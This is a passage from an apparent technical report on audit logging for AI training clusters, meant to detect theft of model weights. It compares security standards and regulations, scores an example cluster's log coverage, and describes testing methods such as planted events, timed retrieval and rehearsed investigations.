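The SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues develops RAND's fifth level into specific controls. Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers can reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its control families don't include NIST's audit family, but Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, and they plan to map those in later versions. The omission therefore doesn't mean that a level 5 cluster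 needs no audit logs.

One of the draft's rules would make logging much easier. It would allow only software that staff had tested and signed to run in Weight Enclaves, and would forbid interactive coding there. A log of signed programs would then be enough to establish most of what code ran, which is very hard to do on a cluster full of notebooks and remote editors. The rule would also slow researchers' work on anything that needs the weights.

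The next table compares these documents on two points that matter in a theft investigation.

| Document | Status for a private developer | Reads of checkpoints | Minimum retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-26-14 | Binding only on systems run for a civilian agency | Covered, as "accessed" data | 1 year |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting a legal duty | Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | 5 years for incident documentation |
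| SB 53 | Law | Left to the developer's framework | None for logs |
| NIST overlay, 2025 draft | Voluntary | Left to the organization | Left to the organization |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Not specified beyond user actions | None |
| SL5 version 0.1 | Proposal | Audit controls still to come | None yet |

M-26-14 is the only one of these official requirements that both requires access to be recorded and sets how long ordinary logs must be kept, but most AI developers don't have to follow it.

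### Scoring the example cluster

Suppose the example cluster belonged to a civilian agency. Besides its 2,048 nodes, assume it has the following equipment:

| Assets | Total | In the inventory | With the required logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute nodes | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| BMCs | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Switches | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Login, gateway and management servers | 84 | 84 | 84 |
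| Storage servers | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Power and cooling controllers | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 5,500 | 5,300 | 5,080 |

The inventory covers 96.4% of the assets (5,300 of 5,500) and is updated daily, which is level 4. The required logs cover 95.8% of the listed assets (5,080 of 5,300), which is also level 4.

The baseline lists ten kinds of activity to alert on. We assume the cluster has well-tuned alerts for all but two, access to data and the quantity of data affected. That is 80% coverage, which is level 3. The logs are encrypted in transit and at rest and protected by hash chains, which is also level 3.

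The weakest element is retention, because the schedule suggested earlier keeps the host audit log searchable for only 30 days. All the logs are retrievable for a year, so retention and the cluster as a whole get level 2. Extending the searchable period for the audit log and the operating system messages to six months would cost about $6,000 a month at the data lake prices given earlier. OMB's definition of "searchable" probably allows a data lake, since an analyst can query it without restoring anything first. Limiting the required audit log to commands that people run would cost less.

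With that change the cluster reaches level 3, the target for July 2027. If someone with a valid account then copied a full checkpoint from a login node, the logs would show the sign-in, the program that did the copying and 14 TB arriving through a switch port. They wouldn't show which files the program opened, because the 120 storage servers don't send logs. Those servers are only 2.3% of the listed assets, but they hold every checkpoint on shared storage.

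Strictly, this cluster fails the baseline, which requires records of accessed data. The score obscures this failure because it gives a storage server and a cooling controller equal weight. The score also depends on where the agency draws the boundary of a system. If the agency registered the storage servers as a separate system, that system would have 0% coverage and be at level 0. An operator who wants an accurate score should score the storage servers separately, whatever the official boundary is.

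Turning on the storage logs would fix the compliance breach, but a theft from inside an approved evaluation job would still look legitimate. If the company learned of the theft as late as Google did in the Ding case, it could have deleted the records months earlier without violating the memorandum.

### Planted events and timed retrieval

One of CISA's two checklists covers whether logging works in practice. According to Help Net Security, it includes checks on whether the data is usable, timely and detailed enough, whether its protections work, and whether staff can tell when logging has degraded. Confirming these points requires testing the logging as well as reviewing the written plan.

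The simplest test is to plant events and see whether their records arrive. Staff create a dummy checkpoint filled with random numbers, so that the test doesn't add another copy of the real weights, and open its shards from different nodes and accounts. The number of events needed follows from a short formula. If a fraction q of opens goes unrecorded, the chance that all n planted events appear anyway is:

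```text
P = (1 − q)^n
```

If the log misses 5% of opens, the chance that it still records all 59 planted events is 4.8%. If all 59 records arrive, the operator can therefore be about 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 5% of opens. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 planted events.

The formula assumes that losses are random, but they often aren't, so some of the planted events should coincide with a busy period such as a checkpoint save or a restart. A setting can also be wrong in only some places. If one of a Lustre file system's eight metadata targets has the wrong mask, planting one file open on each target will reveal the error, while a hundred opens on a single target could all be logged without revealing it.

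When a record arrives, the person checking should also note how long it took, whether it names the right account, node and file, whether it triggered an alert, and whether anyone responded. If nobody reads a correct alert until the next morning, the test has failed, because the weights could have been stolen by then.

A timed retrieval test measures how long an analyst takes to answer a question from old logs. The tester picks a random day eleven months ago and a checkpoint that existed then, and asks which accounts opened it, from which nodes and under which jobs. The timing runs until the analyst has an answer, because restoring the files may not be enough. Nobody may have kept the table that matches file identifiers to names, or the account name may now belong to someone else. Agencies have an extra reason to practice, because M-26-14 requires them to give CISA and the FBI logs after a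 suspected compromise, within the requested time as far as practicable.

Other parts of the system need their own tests. The pass marks below are for the example cluster and are a matter of judgment.

| Test | Example pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Stop the log collector on one storage server without telling the people on duty | Someone investigates within 15 minutes |
| Change one record in a restored copy of the archive | The hash check finds it |
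| Ask for the clock error of ten random machines on a past date | A saved figure for all ten |
| Send a burst of records at twice the normal rate | No sign-in or checkpoint record lost |

The most demanding test is a rehearsal of the whole investigation. One team signs in, runs a job, copies the dummy checkpoint and sends it to an approved outside address, recording each step and its time. A second team is told only that something may have happened in the past month and has to reconstruct it from the logs. Comparing the two accounts shows which steps left no usable record. It can also reveal steps that the second team inferred wrongly, which coverage percentages don't measure.

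The operator should keep a sealed list of planned tests, with their times and accounts, outside the control of the people who run the tests. Reviewers can then check the list before dismissing a suspected theft as a test.
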